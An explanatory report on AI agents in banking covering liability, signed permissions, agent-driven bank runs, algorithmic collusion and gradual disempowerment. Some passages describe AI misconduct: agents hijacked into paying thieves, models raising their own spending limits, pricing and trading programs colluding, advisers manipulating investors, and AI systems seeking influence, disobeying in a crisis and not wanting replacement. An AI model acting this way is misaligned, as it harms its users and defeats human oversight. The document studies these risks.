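In November several American banks addressed this question in their terms of service. Under Wells Fargo's new terms, which took effect on the 24th, instructions from a customer's AI agent "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). According to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), the customer is liable even if the agent misinterprets an instruction or exceeds its limits, unless consumer law provides an exception, and the bank accepts no duty to check whether the customer allowed the transaction. Customers did not have to accept the terms explicitly. The bank told them in *We Are Updating Our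 Online Access Agreement* that the terms would apply if they kept using its online services.

Citi's harsher terms make the customer responsible even when somebody hacks the agent, according to the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026).

Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, limits what a customer can lose to an unauthorised transfer. Someone who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of learning about it loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for someone who takes longer, but it does not cover later transfers if the customer fails to report the first one within 60 days after it appears on a statement. The law behind the rule voids any contract term that waives these protections.

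The protections have a large gap. If a customer gives someone their card or password, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. In the official commentary's example, a relative or colleague exceeds the authority they were given, and the customer is fully liable. Wells Fargo's terms therefore change little when an agent misreads or exceeds its instructions. The man in Ohio would probably lose his money under the existing rule.

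Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so it is unclear how the rule applies to software. A court could treat the agent as the account holder's own tool, or treat the company that runs it as the person given the password. Either way, the account holder would probably have to pay for the agent's mistakes.

A payment by a hijacked agent is harder to classify. Regulation E protects people when a thief gets their password by fraud, and it does not let a bank increase their liability because they were careless. The man could argue that a thief who tricks his agent is no different from one who tricks him. The bank could reply that the payment came from the agent, which had the password with his consent. Citi's terms might conflict with the law in this case.

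The industry's advisers disagree about who would bear the losses. CBA, the trade body for American consumer banks, has argued that the limits on customers' liability may not apply when agents are involved. Dickinson Bradshaw warned in January that banks might be taking on the financial risk of agents' mistakes without realizing it. Lawyers expect the question to reach the courts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

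Regulators are also examining banks' liability policies for AI agents, according to *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 7 December 2026). A day later, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) identified California as one of the authorities asking whether banks were unfairly shifting losses onto customers. Federal banking agencies had left AI agents out of their guidance for much of the year, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

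In Britain, a bank must normally refund a payment that the customer did not consent to, minus up to £35, unless the customer committed fraud or was grossly negligent. The bank has to prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a record that the correct password was used is not necessarily enough. EU rules are similar, with a deduction of up to €50. Giving a password to an unapproved AI agent might count as gross negligence, in which case the bank could refuse the refund.

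Britain and the EU also license companies to make payments from customers' bank accounts. If one of these companies makes a payment the customer did not authorise, the customer's bank must refund it and can then claim the money from the company responsible. This is much better for the customer than having to sue an AI developer. Since October 2024 British banks have also had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending money to scammers, up to £85,000. Those rules were written for cases where a person was deceived, and it is unclear whether they would cover someone whose AI agent was deceived.

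There is a good economic reason not to leave every loss with the customer. A precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the losses it prevents:

cost of precaution < number of users × chance of a loss × size of the loss

Suppose a flaw gives each of an agent's 100,000 users a 1% chance of losing $3,000 in a year. The expected losses total $3 million, so a $1 million repair is worthwhile. But if the users bear the losses, the company that could repair the flaw saves nothing by doing so, unless users would otherwise find out and leave. Each user has an expected loss of only $30 and could not repair the software.

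This is a reason to make the AI company pay when its agent misreads or exceeds a clear instruction, as a New York enforcement attorney proposed at the November conference. Bill Demchak, chief executive of the bank PNC, also wants AI developers to be responsible for accidents, which would benefit his bank. Refunding every loss in full would go too far, because users would have little reason to give careful instructions or set sensible limits. Britain's scam rules address a similar problem by letting banks withhold up to £100 of most claims.

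Panellists at the conference noted that a shopper's grounds for disputing an agent's purchase also depend on whether they paid by credit or debit card. With a credit card, the shopper can usually withhold the disputed amount while the bank investigates, whereas a debit card payment has already left the account.

### A permission the bank can check

Most of these disputes arise because the bank has no record of what the customer allowed. Loosemore proposes giving the agent a permission that other organisations can check. For the man in Ohio, it could work like this:

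1. *He sets a limit.* In his bank's app, he allows the agent to pay his electricity supplier up to $200 a month until 31 March.
2. *His phone signs the permission.* It uses a secret key to calculate a code from the exact wording. The bank holds a matching public key, which can check the code but cannot produce one. If anyone changes $200 to $2,000, the check fails.
3. *The agent makes a request.* It sends the bank the signed permission and asks to pay $140. The company that runs the agent adds its own signature.
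4. *The bank checks the request.* It confirms who runs the agent, whether the permission covers this payment, and whether it has expired or the man has cancelled it. The bank also applies its own limits, and may ask him directly about anything unusual.
5. *The bank pays and sends a receipt.* The receipt goes to the man as well as to the agent, so a dishonest or faulty agent cannot hide the payment from him.
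6. *He can revoke the permission.* The bank marks it as cancelled and refuses the next request, even if the agent has kept a copy. Revocation does not bring back money that has already gone.

The spending check is simple arithmetic. If S is what the agent has already spent this month and a is the new payment, the bank pays only if:

S + a ≤ $200

At the start of the month S is zero, so the $140 payment goes through. A request for $410 fails, and so does an accidental second payment of $140, which would bring the total to $280. The cheaper supplier's $90 fee is within the limit but fails because the permission doesn't list that company. The thief's request fails for the same reason.

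This permission works so well because it is narrow, and the fixed payee protects the man more than the spending limit does. Many people would want an agent to do broader jobs. If the man lets it spend up to $500 a month on groceries at any shop, a hijacked agent could pay all $500 to a fake shop. The limit would cap the loss at $500 a month, but it wouldn't block bad purchases within that amount.

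A subtler problem arises if the agent drafts the permission. Suppose the man tells it to keep the lights on and it proposes a limit of $2,000 a month. He signs without reading, as people often do when software asks for approval. The agent's misreading of his instruction is now part of the signed record, and the bank has proof that he agreed to it. He would be much safer setting the limits himself, in an app that the agent does not control.

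Several companies are developing protocols for giving AI agents permission to act. Meta is working with Sierra, an AI customer service company, on a "personal agent protocol" called Poppy. It covers how an agent identifies itself, gets its customer's permission and deals with a company, for tasks from buying a sweater to applying for a mortgage. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, focuses on purchases. If the user is present, they sign the exact basket and price. If they will be away, they sign rules in advance, such as a maximum price, and the agent may buy anything that meets those rules.

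| Arrangement | Agent does as told | Agent misreads | Agent goes beyond its instructions | Somebody hijacks the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password | Works if the bank does not detect it | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Read-only access | Cannot pay | Cannot pay, but may give bad advice | Cannot pay | Cannot pay, but may leak data |
| Poppy: identification and permission | Works | Stopped only if the payment breaks the permission | Stopped only if the payment breaks the permission | Stopped only if the payment breaks the permission |
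| Google: user signs the exact purchase | Works | Stopped if the user notices | Stopped if the user notices | Stopped if the user notices |
| Google: user signs rules in advance | Works | Stopped only outside the rules | Stopped only outside the rules | Loss limited by the rules |

Identifying an agent does not by itself prevent any of the harmful cases, because a hijacked agent is still the customer's real agent and can prove it. Identification does help against impostors who claim to act for the customer. Poppy's value to a bank therefore depends mostly on how precise its permissions are. Google's exact-purchase approval is the strictest arrangement that still lets an agent make purchases, but it relies on the user reading each request. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, most of the testers approved a plainly dangerous request.

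According to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*, American Express's ACE scheme is meant to ensure that an agent's purchases match what the user intended. The company is also extending its purchase protection to transactions by agents.

None of these schemes controls an agent that ignores them and logs in with a password. Loosemore concludes that organisations also need safeguards that work no matter who or what is using the account, such as spending caps, a fresh confirmation before any irreversible action, and a way to undo mistakes.

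### Are banks protecting customers or cheap deposits?

Banks have a good safety argument against agents that use customers' passwords. Such an agent has far more power than its task requires, the bank cannot see its instructions, and the customer may have no way to recover a loss.

Banks have a large financial interest in keeping AI agents out of customers' accounts. The average American checking account pays 0.1% interest. Albu describes a report in which the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo warned that AI assistants could move idle cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest at all. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

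That figure is an upper limit rather than a forecast, since people and businesses keep some of this money at hand for bills and wages. But even a fifth of it would be more than $9 billion a year. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* similarly describes deposits and credit cards as two sources of income that depend heavily on customers staying put.

Banks told regulators they were concerned that agents might move idle deposits, and regulators privately welcomed the restrictions. A wave of withdrawals could harm people besides the banks' shareholders, because banks use cheap deposits to fund loans. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reported that several of the largest American banks are building their own AI assistants while tightening the terms for everyone else's. A bank's own assistant is unlikely to recommend a rival's savings account, though it may well be easier to secure.

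In *The Right to be Represented by an Agent*, the investor Albert Wenger (2026) argues that people should have a legal right to use an agent in any dealings with a company or government. He says companies already use powerful algorithms against their customers, and gives the example of some banks that used software to put customers' transactions in the order that produced the most bounced-cheque fees. An agent could reduce the disadvantage people have when they face such a system alone. Wenger would make it illegal for Amazon to block people's agents, as it has done with Muse. He doubts that competition alone will solve the problem, because customers find it hard to leave the largest platforms and impossible to leave the government.

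The argument about unequal power is convincing, but it does not mean that a bank should have to admit every agent. People already have the right to appoint someone to manage their money under a power of attorney, and a bank can ask to see the document and refuse requests it does not cover. A similar right to appoint software would let banks require valid permission and a way to revoke it, but would not let them refuse an agent merely because it might move deposits to a competitor.

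Wenger also assumes that an agent's power belongs to its user, but Muse belongs to Meta, which has its own commercial interests. According to the software company OvationCXM, a draft American bill would require online platforms with at least 50 million users to admit outside agents. The company warns that large technology companies could come to control the relationship between banks and their customers. A user's right to be represented by an agent would be worth much less if two or three companies supplied nearly all the agents.

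American rules on what customers may share with outside companies were also unsettled. Berry (2026) reports in *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* that in August the Trump administration was reviewing a proposal on people's rights over their financial data.

A fair test of the banks' motives would be how they respond to an agent that offers a narrow permission they can check. Britain has tried something similar. Since 2022 its competition regulator has required the largest banks to support "sweeping", in which a licensed company automatically moves money between a customer's own accounts. The customer approves this once, sets a maximum for each payment and each period, and can cancel at any time. A saver can use it to move spare cash to an account with a better rate at another bank. An American bank that refused even this would struggle to argue that it was only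 protecting its customers from rogue agents.

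## Could many people's automated decisions set off a financial crisis?

They could, if AI agents controlled a large share of a bank's deposits and had permission to move the money without asking. Neither condition was close to being met in late 2026. But automated trading has caused sudden losses, and the run on Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 showed how quickly depositors can withdraw their money using only a phone. Over the next few years, agents are more likely to cause a slower change by moving idle savings into accounts that pay more interest, so that banks lose a cheap source of money.

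### How sensible choices can sink a bank

Suppose a bakery owner in Oregon keeps $400,000 in her business's bank account and tells her agent to keep the money safe. The agent detects a sharp fall in the bank's share price, moves the money to another bank and sends her a message explaining why. She is fully in charge by the five tests of control, because she can read the log, follow the reasoning, reverse the transfer, run the account herself and hold the agent's maker to its contract.

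If 50,000 customers like her do the same, they take out $20 billion. Suppose the bank owes depositors $100 billion and has $20 billion in cash and $85 billion in loans. It is sound as long as it can wait for borrowers to repay. If it has to sell the loans quickly for 80% of their value, it raises $68 billion, which brings its cash to $88 billion. Without deposit insurance, the depositors who ask for the last $12 billion get nothing. Each agent therefore protects its customer by withdrawing early if it predicts that the others will withdraw. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained this logic for human depositors in 1983.

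None of these customers wanted the bank to fail, and none could have saved it by giving their agent better instructions. An agent told to leave the money in the bank would only have put its owner behind everyone else trying to withdraw. Researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) argue that AI agents in general can behave well individually and still produce bad results as a group. They want to test whether the fees and withdrawal limits that restrain human investors also restrain AI agents.

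Automation could make such a run worse through speed, similar models reacting alike, and feedback between automated systems. Each has a precedent, but none involved today's AI agents. The trading software of 2010 and 2012 followed fixed rules, and people made the withdrawals in 2023.

### Speed: Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million because of 45 minutes of faulty trading. According to a 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), America's markets regulator, a technician installing new software missed one of the company's eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old program, so the old program began to run on the eighth server. It should have stopped once it had filled each customer's order, but years earlier engineers had moved the part that kept count.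 While handling 212 small orders, it made more than four million trades in the shares of 154 companies.

Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the company hadn't designed these messages as warnings and nobody acted on them. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working. That set off the old program on those servers too.

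Knight owned the software, had the right to switch it off and employed the people who understood it best, but it still lost about $10 million for each minute the program ran. Most of the damage fell on Knight itself, which investors rescued within days. A company that sent a faulty update to several million household agents would have the same trouble stopping it, but the households would bear the losses.

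### Similar reactions: Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology start-ups and held their cash. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling investments and needed new capital. The next day, according to California's banking regulator, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of the bank's deposits. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, the bank expected customers to withdraw more than $100 billion on the 10th. Regulators closed the bank that morning.

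The customers had a lot in common. Many were start-ups with the same investors, who were talking to one another and telling the companies to withdraw their money. About 94% of deposits were above the limit for federal insurance, so nearly everyone had the same reason to withdraw. Phones and online banking made withdrawals quick, and news of them prompted more. But the main lesson is that a bank with the same amount of money from more varied customers would probably have had more time.

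*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) simulates this kind of run. The simulated depositors share information over a network based on Twitter activity in March 2023 and differ in how much weight they give to the bank's finances and to what others say.

AI agents could make customers more alike than they would otherwise be. Suppose that on a day of bad news each of n customers has a chance p of leaving, and that ρ measures how strongly their decisions go together, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The share of customers who leave will typically vary around p by:

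σ = √( p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n] )

If a million customers each have a 5% chance of leaving and decide independently, σ is about 0.02 percentage points, so the bank can be nearly certain that about 5% will leave. If ρ is only 0.1, σ rises to about 7 points, and on a bad day close to 20% might leave. Adding customers doesn't help, because a larger n shrinks only the second term in the brackets. Banks have always relied on customers wanting their money at different times, and a shared model could make more of them want it at once.

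The evidence on how alike AI models are is mixed. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models tended to make especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. But in Wang's trading tests, runs of the same model often ended with quite different results, so even copies of one model don't always act alike.

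Models may also be less likely than people to follow the crowd in a panic. In 2025, Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee ran a classic herding experiment on language models. The models relied more on their own information and copied others less than human participants had. But the researchers could induce them to herd by telling them to maximise profit, which is roughly what a customer would ask for.

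### Feedback: the flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. In a joint report that September, staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, traced the crash to a fund company's attempt to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in an already volatile market. The company used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

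High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and soon began trading them back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their own holdings. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

A simplified version shows how the loop works. Suppose other investors trade B contracts a minute, and each contract that the fund sells leads to k contracts of trading as computers pass it around. The fund's sales per minute, s, then settle at:

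s = 0.09B ÷ (1 − 0.09k)

If B is 20,000, the fund sells about 2,000 contracts a minute when each contract changes hands once, and about 6,400 when each changes hands eight times. If each changes hands more than 11 times (k > 11), sales have no stable level and keep growing until something interrupts them.

In 2010 the Chicago exchange's automatic safeguard halted futures trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover. More than 20,000 trades in individual shares had gone through at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values, some at a penny a share. The exchanges cancelled those trades.

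The exchange's owner disputed that the fund's sale caused the fall, and a British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market by placing orders he intended to cancel. Whatever the cause, the programs were following their instructions, and each owner could see only their own part of the loop.

Customers' agents and banks' warning systems could form a similar loop. PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* describes a case in which criminals take over some accounts or block access to them. Companies' cash-management software and AI agents respond to the alerts by moving deposits, whereas a person might ring the bank first. The withdrawals then look like evidence that the bank is in trouble, which could set off more alerts.

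### Barr's warning

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who had led its review of Silicon Valley Bank, applied these ideas to AI agents in a speech prepared for a conference in Milan on 16 November 2026. Customers once had to make transfers themselves, he said, but agents could detect a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move the money at once. This could cause "runs that unfold in minutes", too fast for banks and regulators to respond, according to passages quoted in Charles (2026), *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*.

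Barr also warned that traders who use a few AI models with overlapping training data could react the same way, so one flaw or piece of false information might disrupt a whole market. In the same speech, however, he said that traders did not yet widely let generative AI trade on its own, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). He did not point to a bank run that AI agents had caused.

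A Federal Reserve survey published three days earlier attracted even more attention. International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026) reports that 87% of the people the Fed consulted named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. The worries listed in Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) were cyberattacks, complicated borrowing to pay for AI, and a slowdown in AI companies' earnings that drags down the stock market, so the 87% figure does not show that respondents agreed with Barr about bank runs.

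The survey is also small, since earlier rounds covered about two dozen people at investment firms, universities and similar bodies. The Fed carried it out in September and October, according to 信報財經新聞's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*, so some people may have answered before banks reported finding agents in customers' accounts. The Fed itself judged funding risks to be moderate and pressure on bank deposits to be well below its 2022 peak, according to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值*.

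### A run in ten minutes

Agents could change what happens at the bank with $100 billion in deposits and $20 billion in ready cash. If worried people withdraw $1 billion an hour, the cash lasts 20 hours, which gives the bank time to borrow against its loans, look for a buyer or call the central bank.

Now suppose that agents control 25% of the deposits and move 90% of that money in ten minutes:

$100 billion × 25% × 90% = $22.5 billion

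The bank runs out of cash in about nine minutes and is $2.5 billion short before most of its staff know anything is wrong. By then, little has been withdrawn from the accounts that hold three-quarters of its deposits.

A cap on transfers changes the result a great deal. The bank could limit each agent to moving 10% of a customer's balance a day, unless the customer personally confirms a larger transfer, or it could limit all agents together to $1 billion an hour.

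| Situation | Withdrawals by agents in the first ten minutes | How long the cash lasts |
|---|---|---|
| People only | None | 20 hours |
| People and agents, no cap | $22.5 billion | About 9 minutes |
| Each agent may move 10% of a balance a day | $2.25 billion | About 18 hours |
| All agents together may move $1 billion an hour | $0.17 billion | 10 hours |

The individual cap works better here because agents soon use up their daily allowance. But it depends on customers not lifting it. If every agent sends its owner an alarming message and most owners tap "yes" within an hour, the cap gives the bank only about an hour more to respond.

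The bank also has to enforce the cap itself, because a cap offers little protection against an agent that can change it. According to Charles, nine out of ten AI models managed to raise their own spending limits on digital wallets from the cryptocurrency company Circle, though Charles doesn't describe the test.

Caps can backfire if they apply only in an emergency. American money market funds, which many investors treat like bank accounts, could once charge fees or suspend withdrawals when their easily sold assets fell below a set level. In March 2020 investors pulled money fastest from the funds closest to that level, to get out first. In 2023 the SEC removed the funds' power to suspend withdrawals on this basis. AI agents would probably be even better than people at spotting such a threshold. A daily cap that always applies avoids this problem because there is no threshold to get ahead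 of.

Caps also do not restore money a bank has lost on its investments. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) recommends combining defences, including capital, cash reserves, deposit insurance and central bank lending. Silicon Valley Bank might have lasted longer if it had arranged in advance to borrow more from the Federal Reserve, but its customers would still have had reason to worry.

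### Why it is unlikely soon

Experts consulted in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) think AI agents could cause a bank run but are unlikely to do so in the near future, because of technical obstacles and depositors' inertia.

The 25% figure is also far above anything that existed in 2026. If agents controlled 4% of the deposits in the example, to match the share of American adults who had downloaded Muse by October, and moved 90% of that, they would withdraw $3.6 billion and leave the bank with $16.4 billion in cash. Agents would need to control at least 22% of deposits to exhaust the cash by themselves. The Jerusalem Post's *AI agents threaten bank profits* notes that Muse could see people's accounts but could not transfer money between them, and International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026) reports that large American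 banks were limiting outside agents.

Many transfers between American banks also go through in batches, which gives staff some time to react, and banks often limit how much a customer can send instantly. Deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 for each customer at each bank, so most households have no reason to join a panic. If 60% of the money controlled by agents in the example were insured and stayed in the bank, the agents would withdraw $9 billion instead of $22.5 billion.

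Some of these obstacles are more lasting than others. Agents would remove inertia, at least for people who give them permission. Blocking may end once banks can check an agent's authority. HSBC and Ant Digital have already run an experiment in which an AI agent found a digital service, used it and paid for it from a bank deposit, though customers can't use the system yet.

Deposit insurance should remain in place, but it only prevents withdrawals driven by fear. An agent told to find the best interest rate has a reason to move an insured deposit even when nobody is worried about the bank. If one bank raised its rate and millions of agents responded within the hour, healthy banks could lose a lot of deposits. Withdrawal caps and notice requirements would be more useful than insurance in that situation.

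### A slow loss of cheap deposits

Most discussion of an "agentic bank run" is about a slower loss of deposits, in which customers leave because another account pays more. The bank can respond by raising its own rates. Its profits fall, but its customers still get their money. In an actual run, customers leave because they fear that others will leave first, and the bank may fail within days.

The Financial Times estimated that American banks could lose $500 billion in market value if roughly $20 trillion in deposits always moved to wherever they earned the most, according to The Investor. This would be a one-time fall in the banks' share prices, not a yearly loss. The Investor thinks the estimate is probably too high, because banks would fight to keep their customers.

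Reuters separately calculated what higher savings rates would cost banks in one year. Americans keep about $3.8 trillion in savings accounts, The Jerusalem Post reports, and raising the average rate from 1.9% to 4% would cost banks about $79 billion a year, or about $62 billion after tax at 21%. Investors often value a bank at very roughly ten times its yearly profit, so the banks' combined value would fall by about $620 billion. The two estimates are therefore similar in size, though they count different deposits. *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money* (Mukherjee, 2026) gives McKinsey's main estimate, which is lower, with $65 billion a year at risk for banks worldwide.

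Savers would gain much of what the banks would lose. *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking’s cheapest money* (Beliūnas, 2026) argues that most of the cash would also stay within the banking system, because a deposit that leaves one bank usually arrives at another. Some banks are trying to keep the money by moving it themselves. JPMorgan Chase's Smart Cash tool is meant to shift clients' money automatically between checking accounts and better-paying investments, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026).

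Something similar happened in China without AI agents. Yu'e Bao, a money market fund inside the Alipay payment app, let people earn interest on spare cash with a few taps. By 2017 they had moved $268 billion into it, according to McKinsey. China's banks lost low-interest deposits but did not collapse. In 2017 the fund repeatedly lowered the maximum each person could hold, as regulators worried about its size.

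A slow loss could still lead to a run. Suppose the bank in the example earns 4% on its $105 billion of assets, pays 0.5% on its deposits and spends $2 billion a year on staff and branches, leaving a yearly profit of $1.7 billion. If agents force it to pay 2.5% on deposits, it loses $300 million a year, and it can't quickly raise the rate on loans it has already made. Customers with uninsured deposits then have good reason to be afraid. Banks that hold long-term loans at fixed rates would be the most exposed.

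### Programs that learn to collude

Automated decisions can also harm people when nothing crashes. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program tried different prices, kept track of the profits and gradually favoured whatever paid best. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. The researchers measured the outcome with this ratio:

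Δ = (profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ measures the programs' profits on a scale from zero, the profit under full competition, to one, the profit of a monopoly. If competing companies would earn $100, a monopoly would earn $200 and the programs earn $180, Δ is 0.8. In most of the experiments, it was between 0.7 and 0.9. The programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

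These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which is a serious objection to applying the result directly to real shops. But Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in 2024 that agents running on large language models also reached high prices in a simulated market, and much faster. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. Some evidence from real markets comes from Stephanie Assad and colleagues, who studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software.

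Financial markets may have the same problem. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated AI traders with private information about an asset, and found that they learned to trade less aggressively and share higher profits. Prices then reflected less of their private information. In some settings, the programs punished one another for competing. In others, they had all wrongly learned that aggressive trading was unprofitable, so similar models can produce collusion as well as panic. Barr had warned in February 2025 that AI agents instructed to maximise profit might converge on the same strategies, according to RegReport's *Fed top supervisor urges approach of ‘agility, flexibility’ by regulators* (2025).

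Collusion could cancel much of the benefit that savers expect from agents. Suppose two banks each pay 2% on savings and let software set their rates. If one goes up to 3%, the other matches it the same minute, so neither gains any customers and both pay more interest. The programs could learn to leave the rate at 2%. Customers' agents would keep searching for a better account but wouldn't find one. Competition law in America and the European Union is mainly designed to catch companies that agree to fix prices, and in this case an agreement would be hard to find.

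## Could people lose control gradually, through many separate choices to delegate?

People could lose control gradually if companies and governments stopped needing their work, spending and consent. By late 2026 AI could do far more paid work than a year earlier, but there was little sign that institutions had stopped needing people. Most savers already have little control over the companies whose shares they own, because they hold the shares through funds that usually vote without asking them. In 2026 a very large fund manager began using AI to recommend how to vote.

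### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fullest version of this argument. The term means the erosion of human influence through AI replacing people in many small steps, with no single seizure of power. Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why companies and governments serve people at all, whereas Kaczynski's argument about dependence started with machines that make better decisions than people.

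A woman can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody else wants her work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national output pays for labour, a share that has changed little in a century. Governments likewise need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. An official can apply a harsh rule leniently, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

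The argument has six steps:

1. Markets, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, such as selling addictive products, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
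5. Lost influence in one area makes losses elsewhere more likely.
6. If the losses go far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens to them.

The second step is the most original. People notice elections and boycotts, but they rarely notice the influence they get from being needed to keep everything running, because they have never lived without it.

Competition discourages companies and countries from limiting their use of AI. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to a faster rival, and a country that limits AI may fall behind its neighbours. Employers and students also have less reason to pay for training in work they expect AI to take over, which makes people less useful even before that happens.

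Companies may automate more than is good even for their owners. In the economic model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), competing firms do so much of it that workers and owners both end up worse off. Suppose ten firms sell to the workers they employ. Replacing one worker saves a firm $10,000 a year, but that worker then spends less, which costs the ten firms $30,000 in profit between them. With a saving of s, a total loss of L and N firms, each firm gains by automating if:

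s > L ÷ N

The firm bears only $3,000 of the loss, so it comes out $7,000 ahead. But if all ten firms do the same, each saves $10,000 and loses $30,000. This simplified example assumes that the workers don't find equally good jobs and that owners don't spend their savings on the same products. If these assumptions hold, no firm can solve the problem by holding back on its own.

Culture is harder to measure. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ideas have always needed human followers, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep such an idea going. Their small, harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training material for later models, and other companies' models now adopt the character after a few lines of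 prompting.

Money, culture and politics also affect one another. Companies that profit from AI can spend more on lobbying against limits and on persuading the public to accept it. Some remedies shift the problem from one area to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people depend less on employers but more on the government, which needs their taxes less. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

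### Richer but less powerful

People might keep their wealth, or even gain more, while directing a shrinking share of what the economy does. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs although the economy as a whole is rich.

Suppose people direct 95% of an economy and AI systems direct 5%. The part that people direct grows by 2% a year and the part that AI directs by 10%. If P and M are the starting sizes, g and h the growth rates and t the number of years, then:

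Share directed by people = P(1 + g)ᵗ ÷ [P(1 + g)ᵗ + M(1 + h)ᵗ]

After 50 years people are 2.7 times as rich, but their share of total wealth has fallen from 95% to about 30%. This can happen even if their wealth doesn't fall in any year.

Losing relative power isn't necessarily harmful. Luxembourg has a tiny share of the world economy, and its people live very well because larger countries respect its borders and property. The loss becomes dangerous when people's safety depends on systems they can no longer influence.

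People who are 2.7 times as rich can normally buy more of most things, so absolute disempowerment needs a further cause. Kulveit and colleagues suggest competition for scarce resources such as land and energy. If data centres and automated factories made land five times as expensive, a family with 2.7 times its old income could afford only about half as much land as before.

### When the measurements mislead

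In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explains why people might not notice that they are losing control. He starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to increase somebody's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. He argues that AI would widen this gap by trying a vast number of strategies and keeping whatever improves the measurement.

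At first people would notice the worst results and choose better measures. Later the systems would become too complicated for people to check without other AI systems, trained on other measurements. Christiano imagines investors who own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to improve the world. Their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

This is a serious problem for Kulveit and colleagues' proposal to track the decline with statistics. If AI systems work to improve the statistics, good figures are weak evidence that people are still in control. In a mild example from Anthropic's market experiment, people with the weaker bargaining agent got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair. The experiment shows that people can miss a bad result, but it doesn't show that AI will produce falsely reassuring results, because nobody had designed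 that agent to hide anything.

In the second half of Christiano's account, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while that serves them. A war or cyberattack gives them a chance to stop obeying, so this part of his account resembles a seizure of power. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he also described how delegation could become irreversible. Once people have handed their work to 100 billion AI "employees", nearly all the world's workers are machines that don't want to be replaced.

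### When small harms add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Carnegie Mellon University philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a superintelligent system that abruptly overwhelms humanity, with "accumulative" ones. In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a shock that it could once have survived destroys it.

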